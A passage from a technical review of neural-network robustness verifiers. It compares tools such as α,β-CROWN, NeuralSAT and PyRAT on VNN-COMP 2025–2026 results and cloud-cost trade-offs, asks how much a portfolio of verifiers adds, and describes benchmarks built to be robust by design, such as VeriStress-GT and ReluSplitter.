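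The software failures are also easier to repair. Reshaping an array or converting a network may fix them, which removes the complementarity without changing the mathematics. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) reports that its interface raised verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%. An advantage that one tool has only because another can't read a file may disappear in the next release, so it is worth rechecking before running both. Separating software failures from algorithmic ones matters even more when comparing algorithms, because a tool can solve more instances either by computing better bounds or by accepting more input files.

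### CPU against GPU at the same price

A user can't decide whether to rent a GPU from the separate CPU and GPU rankings. König and colleagues tried to address this using prices from Amazon's cloud service, where a small CPU machine cost $0.0464 an hour and a GPU machine cost $2.176, or 46.9 times as much. They divided the GPU verifiers' time limit by 46.9, which leaves about 77 seconds, compared with an hour for the CPU verifiers.

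The GPU verifiers solved only slightly fewer instances. At a radius of 0.012, β-CROWN's total on MNIST fell from 2,247 to 2,245. BaDNB's total on CIFAR fell by 115 to 2,217, which was still more than twice that of any CPU verifier. Most GPU runs evidently succeed within about a minute or not at all.

In this set of eight, the CPU verifiers add almost nothing at a radius of 0.012. On CIFAR, their relative marginal contributions are all zero. On MNIST, Marabou, Neurify and VeriNet have 0.06 each, and the published shares are consistent with each adding only one solved instance. But over all nine radii, Marabou has the largest relative marginal contribution on MNIST, 0.44, followed by VeriNet with 0.24. VeriNet also solved many instances on tanh networks for MNIST where β-CROWN failed. Running a CPU verifier alongside a GPU one therefore has some value at larger radii and on less common networks.

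The factor of 46.9 depends on several choices, and König and colleagues call the comparison illustrative. The priced machines are stand-ins for the ones that ran the experiments. The GPU machine also has 32 virtual processors, which a GPU verifier may not need. AWS's *Amazon EC2 G4 Instances* lists a smaller machine with the same single GPU and four virtual processors. It costs $0.526 an hour, according to the *g4dn.xlarge* page on Vantage, a site that tracks cloud prices. Using that machine would lower the factor to about 11 and give the GPU verifiers more than five minutes.

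*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification* (2023), an earlier, CPU-only version of the study by König, Bosman and colleagues, gives a seemingly different figure. It puts the price of a GPU machine with 32 cores at about 1.4 times that of an equivalent CPU machine. The two figures agree once we account for how the machines are used. A 32-core CPU machine can work on 32 instances at once, one per core, while a GPU verifier uses the whole GPU for one instance, so the price ratio per instance is 1.4 × 32, or about 45. This ratio applies to someone with enough instances to keep every core busy. For someone checking a single image on a single network, the ratio is closer to 1.4, which makes the case for the GPU even stronger.

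## The annual competition and its repeated winner

König and colleagues ran verifiers with their default settings, whereas the annual competition runs the latest versions with settings that developers can choose for each benchmark. α,β-CROWN has won all six competitions since 2021. It solved 95% of the instances in the main track in 2025 and 94% in 2026, on a machine that cost about as much as its rivals' machines. Adding a second tool could therefore solve few additional instances.

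### The rules in 2025

According to Kaulen and colleagues, each team picked one of three types of Amazon cloud machine that cost about the same. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU. PyRAT, nnenum and SobolBox ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. No team picked the third type, which had 8 virtual processors and an older GPU. The organisers ran all the tools.

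Whoever proposes a benchmark supplies the networks, the properties and a time limit for each instance. The limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours, so each limit is short. It was 116 seconds for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks (ACAS Xu), 100 seconds for image classifiers with 100 classes (CIFAR-100) and 20 seconds for sentence classifiers (safeNLP). König and colleagues, by comparison, allowed an hour. Many benchmarks also test properties other than image robustness, such as whether a controller keeps a drone stable.

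Benchmark proposers for the competition, VNN-COMP, submit a program that generates instances from a random seed. Developers know the networks and the type of property in advance, so they can tune a tool to a benchmark. They can't tune it to a particular image, because they have to fix their settings before the organisers publish the final instances.

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is sat or unsat, and a wrong answer costs 150. A timeout or an error earns nothing. If two tools disagree, the one that answered sat has to supply a counterexample that works when the organisers replay it. Earlier competitions gave a bonus for speed, but the 2025 rules dropped it. If P(t, b) is the number of points that tool t earned on benchmark b, its score on that benchmark is

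score(t, b) = 100 × P(t, b) / (the highest P(u, b) of any tool u)

Negative benchmark totals count as zero, and a tool's final score is the sum over all benchmarks. Every benchmark has the same weight, whatever its size. safeNLP had 1,080 instances and Cersyve, a set of safety certificates for controllers, had 12, so one Cersyve instance counted as much as 90 from safeNLP. Wrong answers carry a large penalty. CORA solved 11 of the 12 Cersyve instances but scored zero on that benchmark because it got the other one wrong.

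A benchmark enters the regular track, which determines the main ranking, if at least half of the entrants vote for it. The other benchmarks go into an extended track with its own ranking.

### The 2025 ranking

The regular track had 16 benchmarks and 2,699 instances. Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings because rounding errors had made some counterexamples fail when the organisers replayed them on different hardware. The official ranking required a counterexample to violate the property exactly, while the alternative allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

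| Place | Tool | Official score | Score with tolerance | Instances solved (official) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 2,575 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 2,437 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 2,092 |
| 4 | CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 1,872 |
| 5 | NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 1,101 |
| 6 | nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 1,596 |
| 7 | SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,439 |

α,β-CROWN had the best score on seven benchmarks, tied for the best on another seven and lost two. The ties were on ACAS Xu, cGAN (image generators), Collins RUL (predictors of aircraft component life), Dist Shift (distorted digits), LinearizeNN (an aircraft-taxiing controller), SAT ReLU (logic formulas written as networks) and TLL Verify Bench (networks with a special lattice structure). NeuralSAT shared first place on all seven, and between one and four other tools joined them on each. In every tie,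 the leading tools had solved all the instances. A portfolio can't solve more than that, although it might be faster.

Choosing the faster verifier for each instance could save some time. On the first ACAS Xu instance, nnenum proved the property in 1.4 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 8.5 seconds, including about six for start-up. On a harder instance from the same benchmark, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 6.4 seconds and nnenum took 32.7. These differences might matter to someone with thousands of easy instances, but they no longer affect the ranking because the competition dropped its speed bonus.

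### Two defeats, and what other tools could add

α,β-CROWN lost two benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and MetaRoom, which tests image classifiers against small camera movements. On MetaRoom, PyRAT scored on all 100 instances and α,β-CROWN on 99. With the tolerance, two of PyRAT's unsat answers turn out to be wrong, and α,β-CROWN moves into a tie for first. PyRAT still has a valid answer for the one instance that α,β-CROWN missed, so a portfolio of the two would have solved that instance.

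α,β-CROWN lost by much more on CIFAR-100, but the margin depends on how contradictory answers are scored. NNV scored on 190 of the 200 instances and α,β-CROWN on only 129. All 190 of NNV's answers were unsat, while α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29 instances. Since 190 and 29 add up to 219, which is 19 more than the number of instances, both tools must have received points for contradictory answers on at least 19 instances. With the tolerance, exactly 19 of NNV's answers count as wrong, and its score on the benchmark drops from 100 to zero.

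NNV's remaining 171 unsat answers include all 71 instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, but they are weak evidence that those networks are robust. Of the 29 instances with a known counterexample, NNV answered unsat on 19 and gave no answer on the other 10. It took between 74 and 80 seconds on nearly every instance it answered, regardless of how quickly other tools solved it. NNV's developers say that one of its methods scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. They do not say whether they used it here, but the near-constant running time suggests they did. A year later, NNV solved 105 instances of this benchmark with no wrong answers, and α,β-CROWN solved 160.

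In the extended track, α,β-CROWN had the best score on eight of the nine benchmarks, tying with PyRAT on two. On the ninth, an object detector called YOLO, NNV scored on 71 of 72 instances and α,β-CROWN on 61. No tool found a counterexample on that benchmark, so the results can't be used to check NNV's unsat answers. In 2026, NNV solved no YOLO instances.

α,β-CROWN left 124 instances of the regular track unsolved: 71 on CIFAR-100, 27 on a benchmark from the CORA team, 25 on TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and one on MetaRoom. Even if other tools had solved all of these, a perfect portfolio would have solved only 4.8% more instances than α,β-CROWN alone. The real figure is lower, because at least 17 of the 27 CORA instances were not solved by any tool.

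A user could also pick the best tool for each benchmark instead of each instance. By construction, this would score 1,600, which is 2.1% more than α,β-CROWN. Nearly all of the gain comes from NNV's disputed result on CIFAR-100, and without that result the gain is one point.

### The 2026 competition in Lisbon

The competition in July 2026 kept the same scoring rules but checked counterexamples more strictly. Ladner and colleagues report that 13 tools entered and that the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0, ahead of Vibecheck (2,278.6), PyRAT (1,813.6) and NeuralSAT (1,725.5). It had the best score on eight benchmarks, tied for the best on 13 and trailed on three. In the extended track, it scored the maximum of 600.

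Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also work on nnenum, created the new verifier Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 instances, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN tied for first place on 13 benchmarks, all of them with Vibecheck, and Vibecheck beat it on two others. Someone choosing a single verifier now has two nearly equal candidates, but running both would help only if they miss different instances.

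α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved, so the other 12 tools together could have raised its total by at most 6.6%.

| Benchmark | Instances | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (vision transformers) | 200 | 77 | 123 | ACT, 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 40 | 160 | Vibecheck, 158 |
| CORA | 180 | 28 | 152 | Vibecheck, 152 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 23 | 177 | Vibecheck, 178 |
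| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 22 | 38 | Vibecheck, 33 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 9 | 36 | Vibecheck, 22 |
| YOLO | 72 | 6 | 66 | Vibecheck and NeuralSAT, 64 |
| Four others | 250 | 4 | 246 | |

ACT, a testing and verification framework from the University of New South Wales, answered unsat on all 200 instances of the ViT benchmark. If those answers are right, they would be the best evidence for complementarity in either year. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed almost every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a wrong unsat answer would probably go unnoticed, as the team warned. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. Its ViT result may still be correct, but a user would want an independent check before relying on it.

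α,β-CROWN's other two defeats were narrow. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck found one more counterexample. On SoundnessBench, a set of networks with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 instances and Vibecheck 53, but α,β-CROWN lost first place because of one wrong answer. Picking the best tool for each benchmark would have added 56 points, or 2.4%. Of those, 38.5 depend on ACT's result and 17 on α,β-CROWN's wrong answer.

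Challenging Certified Training gave other tools an unusually good chance to solve instances that α,β-CROWN could not. Konstantin Kaulen chose its 60 instances by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them with standard settings, including 18 it had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN still solved 38 in the competition, compared with 33 for Vibecheck and 20 for NeuralSAT.

### Benchmarks proposed by the winner's team

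Entrants may propose benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team often does. In 2025, it proposed four of the 16 benchmarks in the regular track: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, SoundnessBench and NN4Sys, which covers networks used in databases and video streaming. α,β-CROWN would still have won without those four, but its lead over NeuralSAT would have shrunk from 137 points to 21 (1,199 to 1,178).

Familiarity may explain part of this. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet date from the 2022 competition, so the team had years to adapt its tool to them. The four benchmarks may also separate strong tools from weak ones better than the other twelve do. Several tools solved every instance on seven of those twelve. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the team had filtered out the images that plain CROWN could verify.

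Seven of the 24 benchmarks in 2026 came from the α,β-CROWN team, but the results suggest that this did not give its verifier a large advantage. On the other 17, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,700 points and Vibecheck scored 1,632.5, so leaving out the team's own benchmarks slightly increases its lead.

The vote doesn't seem to have helped α,β-CROWN either. In 2025 the extended track contained the nine benchmarks that most entrants did not want counted in the main ranking. α,β-CROWN was the only tool to solve any instances on two of them, and including all nine would have widened its lead.

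### The 2022 results reanalysed

König and colleagues applied the same measures of complementarity to the 2022 competition as to the study of 79 networks, so the two can be compared more directly. Among the GPU tools, β-CROWN (their name for the winner) dominated almost everywhere. The CPU tools, however, complemented each other. On fully connected networks, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN, another CPU verifier, each solved many instances that the other missed. Marabou also solved some that β-CROWN did not.

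Results from 2025 follow the same pattern. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances using a GPU. PyRAT and nnenum, running without a GPU on machines of about the same price, solved 978 and 976. nnenum had nine more unsat answers and PyRAT had 11 more sat answers, so together they would have solved at least 987. The two are worth combining for someone without a GPU, but someone who can rent one gains more by switching to α,β-CROWN.

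König and colleagues suggest two reasons why the GPU tools complemented each other less in the competition than in their own study. The competition data covered 17 networks instead of 79, and the entrants had tuned their tools.

α,β-CROWN's dominance has persisted as the competition has grown, so the number of networks can't be the main reason for it. The regular track in 2026 had 467 networks, and α,β-CROWN led or tied on 21 of its 24 benchmarks. The total of 467 overstates the variety, since 381 of the networks come from five benchmarks that each contain many similar networks. But the remaining 86 include transformers, object detectors and models of power grids, a wider range than the 79 image classifiers.

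BaDNB, which beat β-CROWN on the CIFAR-10 networks in the 79-network study, did not enter the competition in 2025 or 2026. α,β-CROWN's recent wins therefore don't show that it would now beat BaDNB on those networks.

The effect of tuning is harder to assess. The α,β-CROWN team keeps a separate copy of its code for each competition and tells users to take the main version for any other purpose, so a user who downloads the main version does not get exactly the code that won. But NeuralSAT came second in 2025, and its developers say that it needs no tuning and runs on all the benchmarks as it is. It solved 138 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, and NN4Sys accounted for 74 of those. This result suggests that careful tuning is not the main requirement for success.

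NeuralSAT fell to fourth place in 2026, although its listed code version was unchanged. Most of its 94 wrong answers that year were on safeNLP, where it scored zero despite solving 89% of the instances. Its drop in rank was due more to the penalty for wrong answers than to a lack of tuning.

Fixing loading errors before the competition may matter more than choosing settings. In the 79-network study, nearly all of β-CROWN's failures on MNIST were errors, not timeouts. Competition teams see the network files months ahead and can repair whatever their tool fails to load. Separating the two effects would require running the same version of α,β-CROWN on the same instances three times: as downloaded, with the loading errors fixed, and with tuned settings.

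### Several methods inside one tool

α,β-CROWN is itself a combination of methods. It uses a gradient-based attack to look for counterexamples and bound propagation to look for proofs. If neither settles the instance, it splits the instance in one of two ways.

For networks with few inputs, the tool can split the box of permitted inputs into smaller boxes. Halving the range of every input gives only 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-100 network, which has 3,072. For networks with many inputs, the tool instead splits on the states of unstable ReLUs. An extension called GenBaB handles functions such as sigmoid and sine, which have no active and inactive states, by splitting the range of a unit's input. In 2025 the team added a technique that discards parts of a case already proved safe and works with both kinds of splitting. The team reports that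 this cut the running time on some controller-stability problems by more than half.

The tool also tightens its bounds with cutting planes, which are extra constraints that every real counterexample must satisfy. Suppose that the search has ruled out any counterexample in which ReLUs 1 and 2 are both active. In the notation of the MIP encoding, where δ = 1 means active, every remaining counterexample then satisfies

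δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1

Without the new constraint, a relaxation that allows fractional values might use δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.9, which matches no real input. The constraint excludes that point from all later bounds, so a failed branch in one part of the search can tighten the bounds in another.

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can use α-CROWN to tighten the bounds on each ReLU's input and then pass the instance to a MIP optimiser. The mix of methods varies by benchmark, so only certain benchmarks require a licence for Gurobi, a commercial optimiser.

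The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a baseline that gives some idea of what more complex methods add. Kaulen wrote it to run an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stop without splitting. It solved 1,551 instances, about half as many as α,β-CROWN. On a malware-detection benchmark it solved 149 of 150, so the extra methods were hardly needed. On CIFAR-100 it found 33 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved no instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. SuperSimple ran without a GPU and produced 14 wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. But it does suggest that the parts of the winning tool that matter most differ between benchmarks.

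Its competitors combine methods too. NNV starts by sampling inputs in search of a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a loose approximation with star sets, then a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis when possible. This is a sequential schedule like those described earlier, except that all the steps belong to one program. NNV's developers choose the starting point for each benchmark according to the size of the network and its input. PyRAT splits the input on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, MIP and branch and bound on a GPU. NeuralSAT runs the same procedure on every benchmark, but that procedure combines clause learning with bound propagation.

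### Whether the winner counts against portfolios

The competition is strong evidence against the portfolio argument that a user needs several separately developed verifiers to get good results. On these benchmarks, the other tools together could have added at most 4.8% to α,β-CROWN's total in 2025 and 6.6% in 2026, and much of that gain depends on unsat answers that are doubtful or unchecked. A real portfolio would gain less, because α,β-CROWN would have to share its time and hardware with the other tools.

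The leading tools all use several methods, and the winner's developers choose among theirs for each benchmark, so the results do not show that one algorithm is enough. This choice is a form of algorithm selection, made by experts for a whole benchmark instead of by a statistical model for each instance.

The outside tools in a portfolio also usually run independently, so a tool's partial results are lost when it times out. In α,β-CROWN, the bounds from one method improve the linear programs of another, and closed branches supply constraints for open ones. Combining methods inside one program can therefore solve instances that none of them would solve alone, whereas a portfolio of separate tools cannot outperform its virtual best verifier.

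However, the developers chose settings only for the benchmarks they prepared for. A user whose network resembles one of those benchmarks can start from the settings in the competition version. A user with an unfamiliar network has to choose settings without that help or keep the defaults. This is closer to the conditions of the 79-network study, where the best GPU tool on MNIST was not the best on CIFAR-10.

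## Instances built to expose particular weaknesses

The ranking of verifiers changed between datasets in the 79-network study, but the results do not show why. MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers differ in size, training, number of inputs and typical margin, and any of these could favour one verifier over another. Researchers can test such explanations by building instances that are hard for a known reason.

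In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, David Troxell, Yulia Alexandr and colleagues present VeriStress-GT, which generates instances to expose particular weaknesses in verifiers. It builds each network so that a mathematical argument made in advance guarantees its robustness. The correct answer is always unsat, so no verifier can finish early by finding a counterexample. Adjusting settings such as the number of neurons can make an instance harder without changing the answer.

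### Networks that are robust by design

One construction uses pairs of ReLUs of which at least one is always active. Troxell and colleagues call it MEAP, for mutually exclusive activation patterns. The inputs to the two ReLUs in a pair are

z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀)

where w is a list of weights and γ is a positive number. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2γ for every x, the two can't both be negative, and the larger is always at least γ. The network takes the larger output of each pair and uses the smallest of these values as the score of the correct class. All other classes score zero, so if every pair has the same γ, the margin is at least γ everywhere. Both ReLUs are still unstable whenever γ is smaller than ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

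Take a single input between −1 and 1, with x₀ = 0, w = 1 and γ = 0.2. Then z₁ = 0.2 + x and z₂ = 0.2 − x, and each ranges from −0.8 to 1.2. Interval bounds allow both ReLUs to output zero at once, which never happens, so the lower bound on the larger output is 0 and proves nothing. Linear bounds do better. If a and b are the two outputs, the larger one equals b + ReLU(a − b). Using a slope of 0.5 for this ReLU and 1 for the other two gives

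b + ReLU(a − b) ≥ 0.5(a + b) ≥ 0.5(z₁ + z₂) = 0.2

A single pair therefore needs no split, but combining pairs creates difficulty. Suppose a second pair depends on a second input in the same way, and let r₁ and r₂ be the larger outputs of the two pairs. The network computes the smaller of these as r₁ − ReLU(r₁ − r₂). Because the ReLU is subtracted, the verifier must use the line above it. Even when r₁ − r₂ is known to lie between −1 and 1, the resulting lower bound is (r₁ + r₂)/2 − 0.5, which can be as low as −0.3. Splitting on the sign of r₁ − r₂ completes the proof, because the result is then exactly r₁ or r₂. The test instances have up to 128 pairs, so a verifier may have to handle 127 such comparisons.

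The input-corner construction is hard for a different reason. The correct class always scores zero, and every other class k scores h_k(x) − t_k. The function h_k is a sum of ReLUs with no negative weights, so it is convex (bowl-shaped) and reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. The generator evaluates h_k at the corners and sets t_k to the largest value plus γ, which guarantees a margin of at least γ throughout the box. The number of corners doubles with each input, so the generator restricts the scores to depend on a chosen subset of inputs.

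With two inputs between −1 and 1, one such function is

h(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The values of h at the four corners are 2, 2, 0 and 0. If γ = 0.1, then t = 2.1 and the true minimum margin is 0.1. Interval bounds let both ReLUs reach 2 at the same time, which gives a lower bound of −1.9 on the margin. The linear upper bounds on the two ReLUs add up to x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, so they give a lower bound of −0.9. Branch and bound can finish with three cases, but someone who knows that h is convex needs only the four corner values. The test instances contain between 16 and 4,096 of these ReLUs.

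For near-boundary instances, the generator uses a MIP solver to find the exact radius at which a small network's answer can first change, then sets ε to between 50% and 99.999% of that radius. The paired-bias construction resembles MEAP but uses convolutions. It subtracts one ReLU from another with the same input but a larger bias, so the difference is never negative. In the constant-on-box construction, the first layers map the whole box to a single point. In the deep contractive construction, each layer shrinks the perturbation. Two further constructions use attention, the mechanism transformers use to weight parts of an input, and limit how far the attention output can move.

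The last construction uses polynomial networks, whose units raise their input to a power instead of applying a ReLU. It places the box close to a known point on the boundary between two classes. A numerical search from 50 random starting points checks that no other part of the boundary enters the box. The search could miss an intersection, so the robustness labels of the 22 polynomial instances do not have the same guarantee as the others.

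### Five measures of difficulty

Troxell and colleagues define a five-part Difficulty Profile to describe what makes an instance hard. It can be computed from the network and a set of sampled inputs x₁, …, x_N in the box, without running a verifier.

The smallest sampled margin is

M = the lowest m(x_i) among the samples

A small positive M suggests that a counterexample is nearly possible. A verifier then needs very accurate bounds, which should be a bigger problem for methods with loose approximations than for exact methods such as MIP or exact star sets.

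The second part measures the looseness of interval bounds. If L is the interval lower bound on the margin and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, then

G = (M − L) / (|M| + η)

If M is positive, G is above 1 almost exactly when interval bounds fail to prove the property. Bound propagation should do poorly when G is large.

The share of unstable neurons is

U = (number of unstable ReLUs) / (number of ReLUs)

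The count includes smooth units whose slope varies by more than a threshold. Each unstable unit is a possible split, so a high U should make an instance harder for SMT solvers, exact star-set methods and branch and bound on ReLU states.

To estimate the number of local linear regions, Troxell and colleagues take the gradient of the margin at each sample. They divide the gradients by a common scale, round them to a grid and compute

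A = log(number of different rounded gradients)

Many regions should hurt methods that have to divide the box into pieces or cover it with one simple shape.

The effective gradient dimension indicates how many inputs the margin depends on. If g is the gradient at a sample, with one entry g_j per input, then

d = the average over samples of (Σ|g_j|)² / (Σg_j² + η)

The value of d is close to 1 if a single input matters and close to 100 if 100 inputs matter equally. A high d should make splitting on inputs less effective, because halving the range of one input then changes little.

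These measures can be computed for the earlier margin, m(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.1 on the interval from −1 to 1. With enough samples, M = 0.1. The interval bound was −0.9, so G = 1/0.1 = 10. Both ReLUs are unstable, so U = 1. The gradient takes only two values, 1 between −0.5 and 0 and zero elsewhere, so A = log 2 ≈ 0.69, even though the function has three linear pieces. With evenly spread samples, d is about 0.25, because the gradient is nonzero on a quarter of the interval.

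Changing the constant from 0.1 to 0.01 raises G from 10 to 100, even though the interval bounds are exactly as loose as before. G therefore depends on both the looseness of the bounds and the size of the margin, and a high value alone does not show whether loose bounds or a small margin is responsible.

### How well the measures explain timeouts

The corner instances give the clearest evidence for G. They have A = 0 and d close to zero, meaning the margin was almost flat at the sampled points. Verifiers still slowed down or timed out as G grew, so loose bounds can make an instance hard even when its margin has a simple shape.

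In MEAP instances, G, U and d become large together, so one can't tell from them which of the three causes a timeout. Across all the instances, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective gradient dimension was small, so counting unstable ReLUs is a poor guide to difficulty when the margin depends on only a few inputs.

Troxell and colleagues also applied the profile to two benchmarks from earlier competitions. The last 16 instances of MNIST_fc, which uses fully connected digit classifiers, have a G of at least 200,000, far above the rest. Troxell and colleagues suggest that loose bounds are the main obstacle there. In oval21, a set of convolutional image classifiers, at most two of the five verifiers solved any one of instances 10 to 16. These seven instances all have an effective gradient dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value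 in MNIST_fc.

These patterns probably overstate how well the profile would predict timeouts on new networks. Troxell and colleagues tried 22 other measures before settling on these five, and dropped many of the 22 because they correlated weakly with running time or timeouts. They do not claim that the five parts explain all the variation.

A more direct test used the polynomial networks, changing one property at a time and giving α,β-CROWN 300 seconds for each of five instances. It solved all five at every number of inputs from 50 to 300 and every hidden-layer width from 50 to 500. Raising the degree of the polynomial from 16 to 22 reduced the number solved from five to two. Moving the box closer to the known boundary point, from a distance of 0.005 to 0.0001, reduced it from five to one. For these networks, at least, the shape and closeness of the boundary mattered much more than network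 size.

### Solve counts for five verifiers

The main experiment used 225 constructed instances, most with a time limit of 600 seconds, and 120 instances from the two older benchmarks, with a limit of 360 seconds. All verifiers ran on a server with 32 processor cores and no GPU.

| Construction or benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
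| MEAP | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Near-boundary (MILP) | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Input corner | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Paired bias | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Constant on box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Deep contractive | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Dominant-key attention | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed-order attention | 17 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
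| *All constructed instances* | 225 | 193 | 122 | 188 | 160 | 105 |
| MNIST_fc | 90 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 47 | 37 |
| oval21 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 3 |

Unsupported networks account for most of α,β-CROWN's lead. Marabou could not process either attention construction or the polynomial networks, and PyRAT could not process dominant-key attention. The published results also mark nnenum's zeros as unsupported, although the totals suggest that some of those runs were timeouts. (The totals also credit nnenum with 102 solved instances, three fewer than its row-by-row results add up to.)

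On the 168 instances without attention or polynomials, PyRAT solved 143, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT 142 each, and Marabou 122. On the three constructions for which all five verifiers have results (near-boundary, paired bias and deep contractive), NeuralSAT solved 112 of 127 and the other four solved 103 to 105 each. The verifiers are therefore much closer in ability than the totals of 193 and 105 suggest, but they have different strengths.

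These strengths only partly match the predictions from the Difficulty Profile. PyRAT's zonotopes preserve linear links between neurons, which may help explain why it solved every MEAP instance. Marabou solved only two, as might be expected of a tool that must search through many cases. But α,β-CROWN solved 13 and NeuralSAT only six, although both split cases and compute their bounds with the same library, auto-LiRPA. Differences in search or settings are more likely to explain this gap than the quality of the basic bounds. Marabou, which is SMT-based, also did worse than α,β-CROWN on the corner instances, where loose bounds should favour methods other than bound propagation.

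NeuralSAT and nnenum did best on the near-boundary instances. Exact star sets may help nnenum because these networks are small and have tiny margins. PyRAT's average time of 99 seconds is too low for all 12 of its failures to have been 600-second timeouts, so it must have stopped early on at least seven. The generator had already used a MIP solver to find the exact radii for all 31 networks. A MIP-based verifier would therefore be an obvious addition to a portfolio for such instances, and α,β-CROWN's own MIP option might have helped too.

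Size alone made little difference on the constant-on-box instances. Up to 50 layers followed the first layers, yet the four verifiers that could run these instances averaged less than six seconds. Once a verifier finds that the box has collapsed to a point, it only has to evaluate the remaining layers at that point.

### What a portfolio could add

α,β-CROWN was the single best verifier on the 225 constructed instances, with 193 solved. Using the best verifier for each construction would solve 202, a gain of nine instances or 4.7%. Eight of the nine are near-boundary instances that come from using NeuralSAT, and the other is a MEAP instance that comes from using PyRAT.

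The virtual best verifier could solve more than 202 instances, because two tools with similar totals may solve different ones. On the polynomial networks, however, the individual results show that α,β-CROWN solved every instance NeuralSAT did, and that every tool failed on the same six instances. The virtual best verifier therefore solves between 202 and 219 instances, so a perfect portfolio would add 9 to 26 instances (4.7% to 13.5%) to the best single verifier's total.

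These percentages depend on an arbitrary mix of instances. All five verifiers solved all 50 deep contractive instances, and leaving those out would raise the minimum gain from 4.7% to 6.3%. Adding more near-boundary instances would raise it further. Real networks are unlikely to contain these constructions in the same proportions, if at all, so the study is better evidence that verifiers can complement each other than of how much a typical user would gain from a portfolio.

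α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are designed to use a GPU and would probably have solved more instances with one. Troxell and colleagues repeated runs with only a few random seeds, so a difference of one instance, as on MEAP, may be due to chance.

The verifiers' rankings differ more between the older benchmarks. PyRAT came first on MNIST_fc, solving 47 of 90 instances, but fourth on oval21, solving 8 of 30. Marabou came first on oval21 with 20, and NeuralSAT, last on MNIST_fc, came second. Marabou was the single best verifier over both benchmarks with 58 instances solved, but using PyRAT on MNIST_fc and Marabou on oval21 would solve 67, or 16% more. Someone without a GPU could therefore gain noticeably from using two verifiers, and would only need to choose between them by benchmark.

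### Changing a network without changing its answer

In 2020, Dong Xu and colleagues introduced GDVB, which systematically generates instances by taking a seed network and producing variants with different numbers of layers and neurons per layer. They linked verifiers' performance to broad factors such as architecture and the number of inputs.

Later researchers used GDVB mainly to obtain harder tests. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the paper that introduced NeuralSAT, argues that easy benchmarks reward shortcuts such as quick attacks and single-pass proofs, and uses 60 GDVB problems to test the search itself. For *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), Hai Duong, Dong Xu and colleagues generated 38 MNIST networks and paired each with 16 properties. They ran α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB on all 608 combinations for up to 200 seconds each and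 ended up with 90 hard problems.

But GDVB has to train each variant, which changes the function the network computes. The correct answer may change too, and is often unknown. If a verifier does worse on a deeper variant, the cause could be the depth or a smaller margin.

Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, avoid this problem. Their tool, ReluSplitter, makes stable neurons unstable while leaving the network's output exactly the same for every input. Suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between 3 and 7, so that the ReLU is always active. ReluSplitter picks a number in that range, such as 4.5, and replaces the neuron with

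ReLU(ReLU(z − 4.5) − ReLU(4.5 − z) + 4.5)

The two inner ReLUs have inputs from −1.5 to 2.5 and from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable. But the difference between their outputs is always z − 4.5, and adding 4.5 restores z. Each replacement adds two unstable neurons and multiplies the number of combinations of states by up to four, although the two inner ReLUs can never both be active.

To control for network size, Li and Nguyen also made a second version of every instance with the same number of extra neurons but without the added instability. They started from instances that the verifiers could solve quickly, gave the verifiers three times as long on the modified versions, and took the median of five runs on a machine with a GPU.

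| Verifier | Original MNIST_FC instances solved | Destabilised versions solved | Median running time relative to original | Mean running time relative to original |
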